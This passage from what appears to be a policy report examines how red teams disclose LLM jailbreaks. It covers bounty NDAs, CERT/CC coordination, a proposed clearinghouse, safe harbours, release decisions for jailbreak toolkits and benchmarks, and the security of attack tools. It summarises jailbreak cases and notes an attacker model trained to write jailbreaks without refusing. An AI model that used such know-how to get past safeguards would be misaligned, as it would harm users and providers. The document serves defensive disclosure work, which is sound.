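Legal scholars have warned that a company may prefer not to document a risk, because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave speculate that this may explain some unanswered reports. They give no example, and a small, overworked safety team would explain an unanswered email just as well.

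They ask each company to make four changes:

- Write NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. The agreements should also let them notify governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
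- Accept reports all year, on cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- Share data on jailbreaks and defences with other companies regularly.

OpenAI had already met part of the third request when it made its biology bounty permanent in July. None of the four requests would require a company to publish a working prompt.

The companies have given few detailed reasons for their terms. Anthropic says it coordinates the timing of disclosures to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounty don't explain the NDA. A company could defend a long period of secrecy by arguing that attackers may be able to modify a patched jailbreak until it works again, or use it unchanged on another company's model, and that even a general description might let a coding agent rebuild the method.

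These are strong reasons to keep prompts secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies do so. The disagreement is therefore about three smaller permissions: to say that a jailbreak existed, to tell a government, and to tell the other companies whose models it breaks. The third is the hardest to refuse on safety grounds, because withholding a warning from Google doesn't protect anyone who uses Gemini and would mainly help an attacker who found the same method independently.

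Strict terms may also deter researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Hacker News users who criticised the GPT-5.5 bounty, including one with relevant interests who thought the NDA was too much to ask. A few forum comments are weak evidence that researchers are staying away, but some jailbreakers do post their findings on X instead, where they don't need permission to publish and attackers can read the posts.

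### Routes that reach many companies

The team could report its jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, each reported by a different researcher, that worked almost word for word across services. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those eight.

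CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which then offered Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, but X had only 17. The note describes each method in a few sentences and doesn't give the prompts.

CERT/CC's note doesn't show which services were safe by the time it was published. CERT/CC writes that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it lists seven vendors and records that it received no statement from six of them. The seventh, DeepSeek, called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. Some of the others may have made repairs without sending a statement for publication.

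The case shows that one report can reach competitors on three continents without the finder needing contacts at any of them. CERT/CC can also publish on a deadline, unlike a researcher bound by an NDA, but it has no power to make a company reply or fix anything. It rated both jailbreaks low-severity on their own, so the case doesn't show how it would handle a method for extracting weapons protocols, where even a short public description could reveal too much.

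The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information on jailbreaks and defences. This could partly make up for restrictive NDAs, since OpenAI may still be able to pass a finding to Anthropic when the researcher can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. For now, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way of knowing whether the others have heard about it.

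Contests are another way to reach several companies, and they pay for jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize fund for ways of jailbreaking leading companies' models. Contests are more useful to someone looking for a jailbreak than to a team that already has an urgent one to report, since each contest has its own targets and timetable.

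FLARE-AI is an open-source tool meant to reduce the paperwork of reporting AI flaws. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *FLARE-AI*) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

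Even someone who finds the right channel may misunderstand what it covers. Longpre and colleagues found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for someone trying to report it. A red team whose software saves every answer could unintentionally store such material.

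Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at AI companies, bug bounty platforms, incident databases and universities. Red teamers tried the tool by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted short forms, but people who receive the reports wanted detail. Developers need to know which version of a model failed and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

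FLARE-AI's reporting process has eight steps and only six compulsory fields. The reporter first answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the answers determine which later questions appear. The software then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' systems can read. The reporter can download the report and send it personally, in which case FLARE-AI neither stores nor forwards it, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once.

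Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all worked with its designers, which is encouraging, but helping to design a form doesn't commit them to act on the reports submitted through it. The hypothetical team could save several hours of filling in forms and still get five different responses, or none.

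### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each report on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would get a limited embargo to make repairs. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how long each company took.

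For the hypothetical team, this would replace five negotiations with one. It would also settle whether an agreement with OpenAI prevents the team from warning Anthropic. The statistics might be the most valuable part, because they would pressure slow companies without revealing any prompts.

The plan has two weaknesses. A clearinghouse would hold unpatched jailbreaks for most of the leading models, so a thief could steal more jailbreaks from it than any one red team holds. It would also depend on the companies for money and cooperation. A company that ignores email today could decline to join, and the clearinghouse would then have the same trouble CERT/CC had in 2025. A government could require companies to take part, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly ask for voluntary action.

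### Legal protection for good-faith testers

The team takes some legal risk before it reports anything, because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the company's usage policy. The company could close the team's accounts or, in principle, sue. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either if the tester acts in good faith.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The second matters more from day to day, because a lawsuit against an academic would be rare and embarrassing for the company, while an automated system can ban an account in seconds and stop the research.

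In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the rules, but it doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. The rules also put jailbreaks out of scope, so it is doubtful whether someone testing for them has any protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same gap across the industry.

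Anthropic asks researchers not to disrupt its systems, for example with "tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic". A jailbreak toolkit is such a tool, so a red team should get written permission before running one, even if it could test a few prompts by hand without asking.

HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that choose to adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne in May (Anthropic, 2026) and replaced it with a bounty. HackerOne's record for the older programme lists the platform's standard safe harbour but leaves the entry for the AI version blank. Both entries are blank for the bounty. A blank may mean only that nobody filled in the field, but a researcher couldn't rely on it in court.

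US copyright law offers little extra help. It bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with an exemption for good-faith research into software security. Researchers asked for a similar exemption to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of service and control over accounts, not from the copyright ban. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account, so the refusal probably harmed testers less than it first appears, but it left them dependent on the promises each company chooses to make.

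These promises also bind only the company that makes them. If a team tests models from five companies, even a generous safe harbour from Anthropic does not protect the team from the other four.

### What changes when the finder has a toolkit

Most reporting channels are designed for someone who has found one flaw. A toolkit can find hundreds in a week, and more when a company releases a new model. Filing a separate report for each of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 would overwhelm the recipient, and many of the reports would describe variations on the same few ideas.

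Companies are already struggling with machine-generated reports of ordinary software flaws. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that poorly researched AI-generated submissions are making it harder to spot real vulnerabilities. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme after a similar surge. Anthropic's bounty rules let it close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners, and it pays only once for flaws that share an underlying cause.

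Anthropic's models find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, and its approach to reporting them is a reasonable model for a toolkit's owner. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company says that a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it sends a report. It also says that it labels findings that came from AI, includes a possible fix where it can, and contacts a project before sending a large number of reports.

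A red team could adapt this by sending one report per underlying weakness, with a few confirmed examples and the success rate for each model version. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a company may not need many more examples than that. The team should report the most dangerous weaknesses first.

Keeping records of the reports quickly becomes a lot of work. Twenty weaknesses that each affect five companies make a hundred cases, each with its own dates for the report, reply, repair and agreed publication. If one company repairs a weakness in a week and another takes four months, the team has to decide whether to delay publication for all five. The team should agree on a rule for this with the companies before the first report, when nobody yet knows which company will be slowest.

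Retesting raises the question of whether to share the toolkit itself. A company given a single prompt can confirm that it has stopped working, but learns little about slightly different prompts. To be 95% confident that a family of attacks succeeds less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 randomly chosen attempts from that family to all fail (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Writing that many by hand for every weakness and every new version of a model would be laborious.

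The toolkit's owner can run the retest itself and send the company the scores. This keeps the software in one place, but the company has to wait for the owner and trust the owner's scoring. The owner can also let the company's engineers run the tests on its servers. They then get results on demand, but anyone who can read the logs can copy the prompts. Handing over the part of the toolkit that generates one family of attacks is the most convenient option for the company and the hardest to reverse. Its engineers could use that part to attack a competitor's model, or intruders could steal it.

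For most weaknesses, a retest by the toolkit's owner is probably good enough. Only companies that are fixing a whole class of attacks and need to test many times a day should get a generator. The owner should also check the terms before attaching any code to a bounty report. Anthropic's bounty rules give the company full rights to use the submitted data and to share details with third parties where necessary. These terms are sensible for a single flaw, because other companies may need to help fix it, but an owner who wants to control who receives the toolkit would need a separate agreement.

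## Deciding which parts of a toolkit to publish

After telling the affected companies about a jailbreak, a red team still has to decide what to publish. It can decide separately about each part of the toolkit, because reviewers can check many claims without the artefacts that attackers most want.

### What each part offers reviewers and attackers

| Artefact | What reviewers can do with it | What attackers gain |
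|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Ask the company about it | A reason to look for it |
| Aggregate results | Compare them with other tests | Very little |
| Class of method | See which kinds of attack the test covered | A starting point, if the class is new |
| Full description | Look for mistakes and rebuild the attack | Often enough to rebuild it too |
| Code | Rerun the test and find bugs | A working attack with little labour |
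| Working prompts | Confirm individual results | Immediate use until a company blocks them |
| Judge | Rescore the answers | A guide for automated searches |
| Per-model results | Check the ranking | The name of the easiest target |

The evidence reviewers need depends on the team's claim. If a team claims only that one model has a universal jailbreak, it can demonstrate the jailbreak to a few trusted people, and nobody else needs the prompt. If it claims that its search method beats earlier ones, other researchers need the code to test the comparison. A claim that a model resisted every attack needs the most evidence, because a weak set of attacks would give the same result. Reviewers then have to see the failed attacks, some of which may still work on another company's model.

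The hardest decision is often whether to publish the full description of an attack. Coding agents can rebuild many attacks from a paper, so a team that considers its code too dangerous to publish should probably describe only the class of method.

A judge is easier to publish in part. The team can release its scoring rules and error rates, so that readers know what counted as a success, and keep the judge itself private.

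Artefacts that seem harmless separately can reveal more together. For example, a reader who has both a list of the papers behind a toolkit and a success rate for each class of method can guess which paper's method to rebuild first, though either alone reveals little. The team should therefore consider each new release alongside everything it has already published.

### Release decisions since 2023

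*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that software could generate jailbreaks using open-weight models and that many of them also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues told the companies hosting the closed models before publication, then released the method and code in full. On their website, they showed only fixed examples they considered too vague to do much harm.

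"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) argued that its technique was straightforward, resembled earlier work, and could have been discovered by any dedicated team. It also argued that release would add little harm "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, and predicted that the risk would grow as AI systems began to act autonomously. AI systems have since begun to do so, and a team with a comparable discovery today would need a new argument for releasing its code.

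The advance notice gave the companies only limited protection. Zou and colleagues expected the exact strings in their paper to stop working after a while, but anyone with the code could generate new ones.

Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a more cautious disclosure from 2024. Microsoft found a jailbreak that worked on seven models from six companies. It told the affected vendors and added protections to its own products, then published the method in June. It also added the attack to PyRIT, its open toolkit, so that customers could test their own systems.

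The method was simple enough that the PyRIT version probably gave attackers little beyond the published description. The larger risk was that some vendors might not have finished fixing their models, since Microsoft reported only its own repairs. One of the seven models, a version of Meta's Llama 3, was open-weight, so existing copies would stay vulnerable.

Some later researchers have withheld much more. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, catalogued 41 weaknesses in systems built around language models and divided the evidence into two sets. The public set contains the test protocol, edited prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Only peer reviewers and affected companies can get the full transcripts.

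In the public examples, Schwarz replaced sensitive details such as file paths and system commands with placeholders, but kept the order of the steps so that readers could follow how the weakness arose. This probably stops people who would only copy and run the text, but it does less against a programmer or someone with a coding agent, who can fill in a standard command.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three leading models in 15 automated conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, but released the code, the judging system and the logs. Researchers can request the withheld material.

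The paper also lists, among the infrastructure it releases, a large attacker model trained to write jailbreak prompts without refusing. Someone who has that model needs the withheld prompts much less, since it can write others. The model succeeded in four of 15 conversations, so it may not be very useful to an attacker. But a team that thinks its prompts are too dangerous to publish should be at least as careful with the software that wrote them.

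Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any vendor, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known and no new technical flaw was involved. This is a weak reason, because a company may know about a class of jailbreak without knowing that a particular version works on its newest model. A private email also would not have helped attackers.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons faced most of these choices at once when it released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and explains the decisions about what to publish. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

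| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack; averages across all models for each hazard and attack category | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Attacks | The classification of attack types | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts and code |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, instructions and decision thresholds |

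MLCommons withheld the attacks partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. The second reason also applies to the judge, because a developer who knew the judge's instructions could tune a model to score well without making its answers safer.

MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible, since it couldn't take back published results. It also assessed each artefact by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. Most people who read a table about weapons requests will do nothing dangerous with it, so the typical harm is close to zero. The worst realistic case is that a capable group uses the table to choose a model and gets help it couldn't have found elsewhere.

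For each hazard, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had lawful uses. They also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether they mainly lacked information or physical materials. If materials are the main obstacle, a model's answer helps them less.

MLCommons reached different conclusions about the two categories that received the closest scrutiny. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialised knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for individual models in future, because child safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to abuse. It expects to do so even though this is the one category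 whose content has no lawful purpose.

The worst-case test can't settle whether to release a working prompt or a single average, because the worst realistic harm from a biological weapon is equally severe in both cases. A team also has to ask how much each artefact would help an attacker. Elsewhere in their report, Maple and colleagues recommend asking whether a disclosure merely documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. That question distinguishes a prompt from an average better than the worst-case test does.

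FAR.AI disclosed more about individual models than MLCommons did, publishing estimated jailbreak costs for each model and domain. It tested hosted models, whose makers could respond by improving their safeguards. MLCommons tested open-weight models, whose makers can't improve the safeguards in existing copies. However, a table of the weakest models is of little use to attackers who can strip out a model's refusals.

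### Results too uncertain to publish

MLCommons withheld each model's results for every hazard in this release, including the less dangerous ones, because it couldn't give them proper margins of error. One of its member organisations had argued that results this sensitive must be accurate. Even if nobody misused the results, a wrong score could damage a developer's reputation or lead a buyer to choose the less safe product.

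The samples were small. Each model answered 24 plain requests per hazard, so each unsafe answer added about four percentage points to its baseline score for that hazard. The average baseline of 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers out of 192. If one model gave three unsafe answers out of 24, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 4% to 31%.

The judge was a bigger problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human ratings, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had made mistakes at those rates in the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have scored about 38% unsafe. The average score under attack was only 18.7%, so the judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the comparison. Its published error rates therefore can't be used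 to correct the results.

This supports the decision to withhold the detailed scores, but it also casts doubt on the overall scores MLCommons published. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which should cancel errors that affect all models equally. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may vary between models and so won't cancel.

MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice, much less than CERT/CC's usual 45 days. But MLCommons was about to publish scores, not working attacks, so the developers had less to repair beforehand. Because all the models were open-weight, a developer could have stopped publication only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did.

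Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, Maple and colleagues mention only one such review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code. A review from outside the consortium would be more convincing, especially since Google made two of the eight models and one of the report's co-authors works at Google DeepMind.

One mistake shows how much readers have to take on trust. After running the tests, the team noticed that one attack had used an Alibaba model to write its prompts, and that the same model was among the eight under test. This could have made the model look worse than it was. The team disclosed the overlap, kept the result and calculated the largest possible effect. If 11 attacks have equal weight and the model's overall unsafe rate is R, removing one attack can lower the rate by at most:

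(1 − R) / 10

At a rate of 40%, for example, the reduction would be at most six percentage points. The team concluded that the change wouldn't alter the model's grade. Readers couldn't have discovered the overlap themselves, because MLCommons doesn't name the attacks.

### The case for open artefacts

JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, has the opposite policy. According to Maple and colleagues, submissions must include open artefacts so that other researchers can reproduce the results. Under that rule, an outsider could have found the overlap with Alibaba's model.

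Another argument for openness is that MLCommons couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the papers from which it took its attacks. Some researchers had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others required the answer to accomplish the harmful goal. Differences in the models and settings also mattered. If every paper came with its prompts, answers and judge, researchers could find out which of these differences explained a mismatch.

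Open tests become less useful as developers train on them. Maple and colleagues cite an assessment called BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifetime.

The better policy depends on what the benchmark is for. Researchers studying why one attack works better than another need open artefacts, and releasing these adds little risk when the attacks have been public for years. Someone choosing a model to buy needs a test that its developer couldn't prepare for. Neither purpose justifies requiring a researcher to publish a new universal jailbreak for biological weapons before companies have dealt with it.

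Benchmarks can also combine the two. SORRY-Bench, another academic test, restricts access to its prompts and issues them in numbered versions. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that supplied the 264 plain requests, has a public practice set and a private official set. MLCommons could similarly publish old attacks as it replaces them, which would let outsiders check past results without exposing the current test.

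### What authors of hacking-agent papers do

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined how researchers handle a related kind of dangerous software. They collected 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. These agents attack networks and websites rather than AI models. The agents' developers got past a model's safeguards only when the model refused to help.

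| What the papers report | Share |
|---|---|
| Protecting the authors' own test environment | 91% |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Releasing code or attack prompts | 50% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 7% |
| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0% |

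The gap between recognising misuse and acting on it depends partly on definitions. Happe and Cito counted a measure as concrete if the authors disclosed a flaw, restricted their code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Another 43% of the papers don't mention whether the code is available, and some of their authors may have kept it private for safety without saying so. On the most generous count, which includes those papers and general security advice, 38 of the 54 took some measure.

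Nine papers describe getting past a model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the provider. The audit covers only what appears in the papers, so some authors may have told the provider without writing it down. However, three other papers mention contacting providers about dangerous abilities in their models, which suggests that authors considered a bypass too ordinary to report.

Jailbreak researchers may well do better at reporting flaws, because the bypass is their main finding. Zou, Microsoft and Schwarz all contacted the affected companies. The audit is more relevant to red teams that build general attack software, since they may bypass a model's safeguards to make their tools work and never think of the bypass as a flaw worth reporting.

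Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% discussed misuse, compared with 44% of the others. Publishing code may lead authors to write about the risk. Whatever the reason, discussing misuse is poor evidence that a paper's authors restricted anything.

### Conference rules in 2026

Conferences can influence which parts of a toolkit researchers release because researchers need conferences to publish their papers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means a conference either encourages the item or asks for it only in some cases.

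| Conference | Ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Measures against harm | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
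| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but the last two give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. Happe and Cito doubt that even the stricter rules will close the gap they found, because authors can satisfy most of those rules by describing possible harms. They would ask authors directly about the conditions of release and how defenders can protect themselves.

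USENIX, the association behind the first conference in the table, had the most detailed rules. Authors had to explain why they decided to publish, whom they had told about any vulnerability, and what happened next. USENIX expected them to report a flaw as soon as they found it unless they had a convincing reason to wait. It also told them not to rely on what earlier researchers had done, and warned that the most ethical choice is sometimes "not to publish the research after it is complete".

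USENIX required authors to share the artefacts needed to evaluate their work, starting at submission. It accepted some reasons for withholding them, such as keeping an attack from being used before defences are in place, but would reject even a provisionally accepted paper if its authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason. Under secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, a guide for security researchers, reviewers judge the reason, and authors who fail to persuade them must share the artefact or lose the paper. The guide also requires a permanent archive instead of an ordinary GitHub page, which makes a mistaken release even harder to undo.

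The exception for attacks fits ordinary software flaws better than jailbreaks. It seems to rely on defences eventually being ready, which may never happen for a jailbreak. Authors could therefore argue for withholding their prompts indefinitely, and reviewers would have to decide whether they were being cautious or making an excuse not to share them.

A more practical difficulty is that USENIX accepted papers only if any artefact submitted for review remained publicly available. Authors therefore had to either agree to publish their attack code or withhold it from reviewers and offer only an explanation. The published rules left no obvious way for reviewers to inspect dangerous code in confidence.

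NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results, but accepts a description instead of the code. It recommends controlled access for models with a high risk of misuse, and tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The disclosure rule fits jailbreaks poorly because some companies have no clear procedure, and Anthropic's private biology programme requires the company's consent for any disclosure. Taken literally, the rule would let a company decide whether criticism of its safeguards could appear at the conference.

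NeurIPS can reject or retract papers that violate its code of ethics. However, according to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), papers get a separate ethics review mainly when ordinary reviewers flag a concern, and the main reviews alone decide acceptance. If the ordinary reviewers don't recognise that an artefact is dangerous, an ethics reviewer may never see it.

### Gated access

With gated access, a researcher or organisation keeps an artefact off the public internet and shares it only with people they approve. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for conference papers, which would provide the confidential route that the USENIX rules lacked.

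Authors would sort their evidence into three tiers. They would publish evidence if doing so created no material risk. If it was too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel or approved auditors would inspect it, and the paper would summarize the results, explain the redactions and state what the reviewers had seen. If even confidential review was impossible, the authors could mention the finding as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

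The proposal gives authors a reason to show as much evidence as they safely can, because they may claim less if they show less. A company could still announce an unsupported claim on its own website, but it couldn't cite the conference's approval.

Authors might also exaggerate the danger to avoid the work of public release. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the choice of tier, and let the panel move evidence into the public tier if it isn't sensitive enough to restrict. This depends on finding reviewers who understand jailbreaks, have no stake in the result and can store the material securely, and there may not be many.

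The reliability of gated access depends on who runs it. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, offers some of the withheld material to "verified AI safety researchers", but one person has limited means of checking strangers' identities and may stop answering requests in a few years. A large organisation can keep checking identities and answering requests for longer, but it may favour its own members or refuse its critics.

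Every copy the team hands out can also leak. An auditor who only needs to check the scoring could read a random sample on the holder's computer. If 5% of the scores are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This would reveal careless scoring without anyone taking a copy, but it wouldn't show whether the team had chosen a fair set of attacks.

### Delayed release

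A team can also publish the results now and the code or prompts later. This gives companies time to respond and still lets outsiders check the work eventually. But the slowest company may not have finished its fixes by the release date.

Conference embargoes also end on a date set by the conference calendar, however long repairs take. In its first 2026 cycle, USENIX asked authors for final papers by 15 January but would hold a paper back until 12 August if they requested an embargo, which allowed nearly seven months for repairs. Papers from the second cycle came out on 12 August, two months after their final deadline.

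Delaying release also makes the evidence less useful. By the time a team releases its prompts, the company may have replaced the model, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the original test. Meanwhile, attackers may have rebuilt the method from the paper the team published earlier. A delay is therefore more useful for working prompts than for code whose full description is already public.

### Cryptographic commitments

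A researcher who keeps an archive private could quietly change it after critics ask questions. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The researcher runs the archive through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint:

fingerprint = H(archive + random number)

Changing even one character of the archive changes the fingerprint completely, and finding another archive with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The researcher publishes the fingerprint with the paper and keeps the archive and random number secret. An auditor who later receives both can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the archive hasn't changed. The random number matters most for short files, because without it an attacker could guess a secret prompt and check each guess against the published fingerprint.

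Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a commitment, or digital fingerprint, for the restricted archive. If the fingerprint is shared privately, recipients can check that they all received the same data only by comparing fingerprints. Publishing it with a reliable date would be better, because that would stop the researcher from giving different people different versions and would reveal nothing about the archive.

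Only someone who has the whole archive can check a single fingerprint of it. A team that wants auditors to see just a sample could instead commit to each transcript separately. An auditor could then choose 60 at random and verify those without receiving the rest.

A commitment doesn't show that the evidence is true. A researcher can commit to invented transcripts, leave out failed tests before calculating the fingerprint, or use a judge that makes frequent mistakes. The commitment also becomes useless if the researcher loses the archive or refuses to show it to anyone. A team that relies on a commitment has to keep its most dangerous files intact for years, even though deleting them would be safer.

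## Securing unpublished toolkits, and the law on attack tools

A red team that withholds part of its toolkit has to keep that part secure for as long as its misuse would be dangerous. The working prompts, the software that generates new ones, any specially calibrated judge and the transcripts of successful attacks need much more protection than code that only packages public techniques, which can be secured like other private software. A prompt becomes less dangerous once companies block it, but a transcript containing a correct weapons protocol stays dangerous indefinitely.

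### Custody measures and their gaps

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage for working prompts | An intruder who steals the code also getting the attacks | Theft from the machine that runs the tests |
| Access by role | People copying material they don't need | People whose jobs require the material |
| Logging | Large-scale copying that nobody notices | A few prompts copied during normal work |
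| Vetting users | Access by strangers under false names | An approved user who is careless or gets hacked |
| Marked copies | Anonymous leaks | A leaker who rewords the text |
| Limits on targets | Tests on systems without permission | Anyone with the source code, who can remove the limit |
| Deletion when a contract ends | Forgotten copies on old customers' computers | Backups, hidden copies and memory |

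A team can keep its working prompts on a separate server that runs the tests and returns only the scores, so most of the staff never see an attack. An intruder who breaks into that server would still see all the prompts. Testing also spreads the prompts, because the provider of a hosted model receives each one and may log it. If a team tries a new jailbreak on five companies' models, there may be five more copies of it before the team has reported it to anyone.

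FAR.AI limited access by role when it had outside experts review its harmful requests without showing them the attacks. Limiting access by role works less well for the most skilled red-teamers, who need most of the material and remember much of it.

Alerts for unusual downloads catch bulk copying better than careful theft. Suppose a library holds 20,000 prompts and the system raises an alarm when anyone opens more than 100 in a day. A patient thief would need 200 days to copy the whole library without setting off the alarm, but could take the ten best prompts in a few minutes. The team should therefore require a second person's approval to open the most dangerous prompts, even if someone wants only one. The access log should identify each prompt by number, because a log that stores the full text is another copy to protect.

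A team can mark copies of a document by varying the wording slightly for each recipient. Two interchangeable phrases at each of ten places give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct versions. If a copy appears online, the team can tell whose it was, but not whether that person leaked it or was hacked. Two recipients can find the marks by comparing their copies, and an AI model can remove them by rewording the text. Marks suit reports better than prompts, because a small change of wording can stop a jailbreak from working.

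Limits on what a toolkit can target are most reliable when the holder runs the toolkit on its own servers, as OpenAI does with its hosted red-teaming service. The holder needs to approve the specific model and account, not just the web address, because cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock offer several companies' models through one service.

FAR.AI's application form and MLCommons' controlled reviews limit who sees sensitive material, but controlling what approved people do with it afterwards is harder. When a contract ends, whoever shared the material usually has to trust the recipient's written assurance that it has deleted its copies, and a model developer may want to keep old attacks for retesting.

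### The FireEye theft

On 8 December 2020, the American security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used to test customers' defences. According to FireEye (2020), the tools ranged from simple scripts to entire frameworks similar to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Many were already public. Others were FireEye's own software or public tools it had modified to avoid basic detection.

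FireEye didn't know whether the thief would use the tools or publish them, so it prepared for both. When it announced the theft, it released hundreds of detection rules in formats that free security programs such as Snort and ClamAV could read, so organisations could look for the tools without being FireEye customers. It also listed the software flaws the tools exploited, so defenders could patch them, and shared its countermeasures with partners, including the US Department of Homeland Security.

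FireEye said it had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, and CISA wrote in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) that it had received no reports of malicious use. Both statements date from the day of the announcement, so they don't show whether anyone used the tools later. The rules helped only the organisations that installed them. John Bambenek, a security researcher, told Dark Reading (*Nation-State Hackers Breached FireEye, Stole Its Red Team Tools*) that getting them widely adopted would be the challenge.

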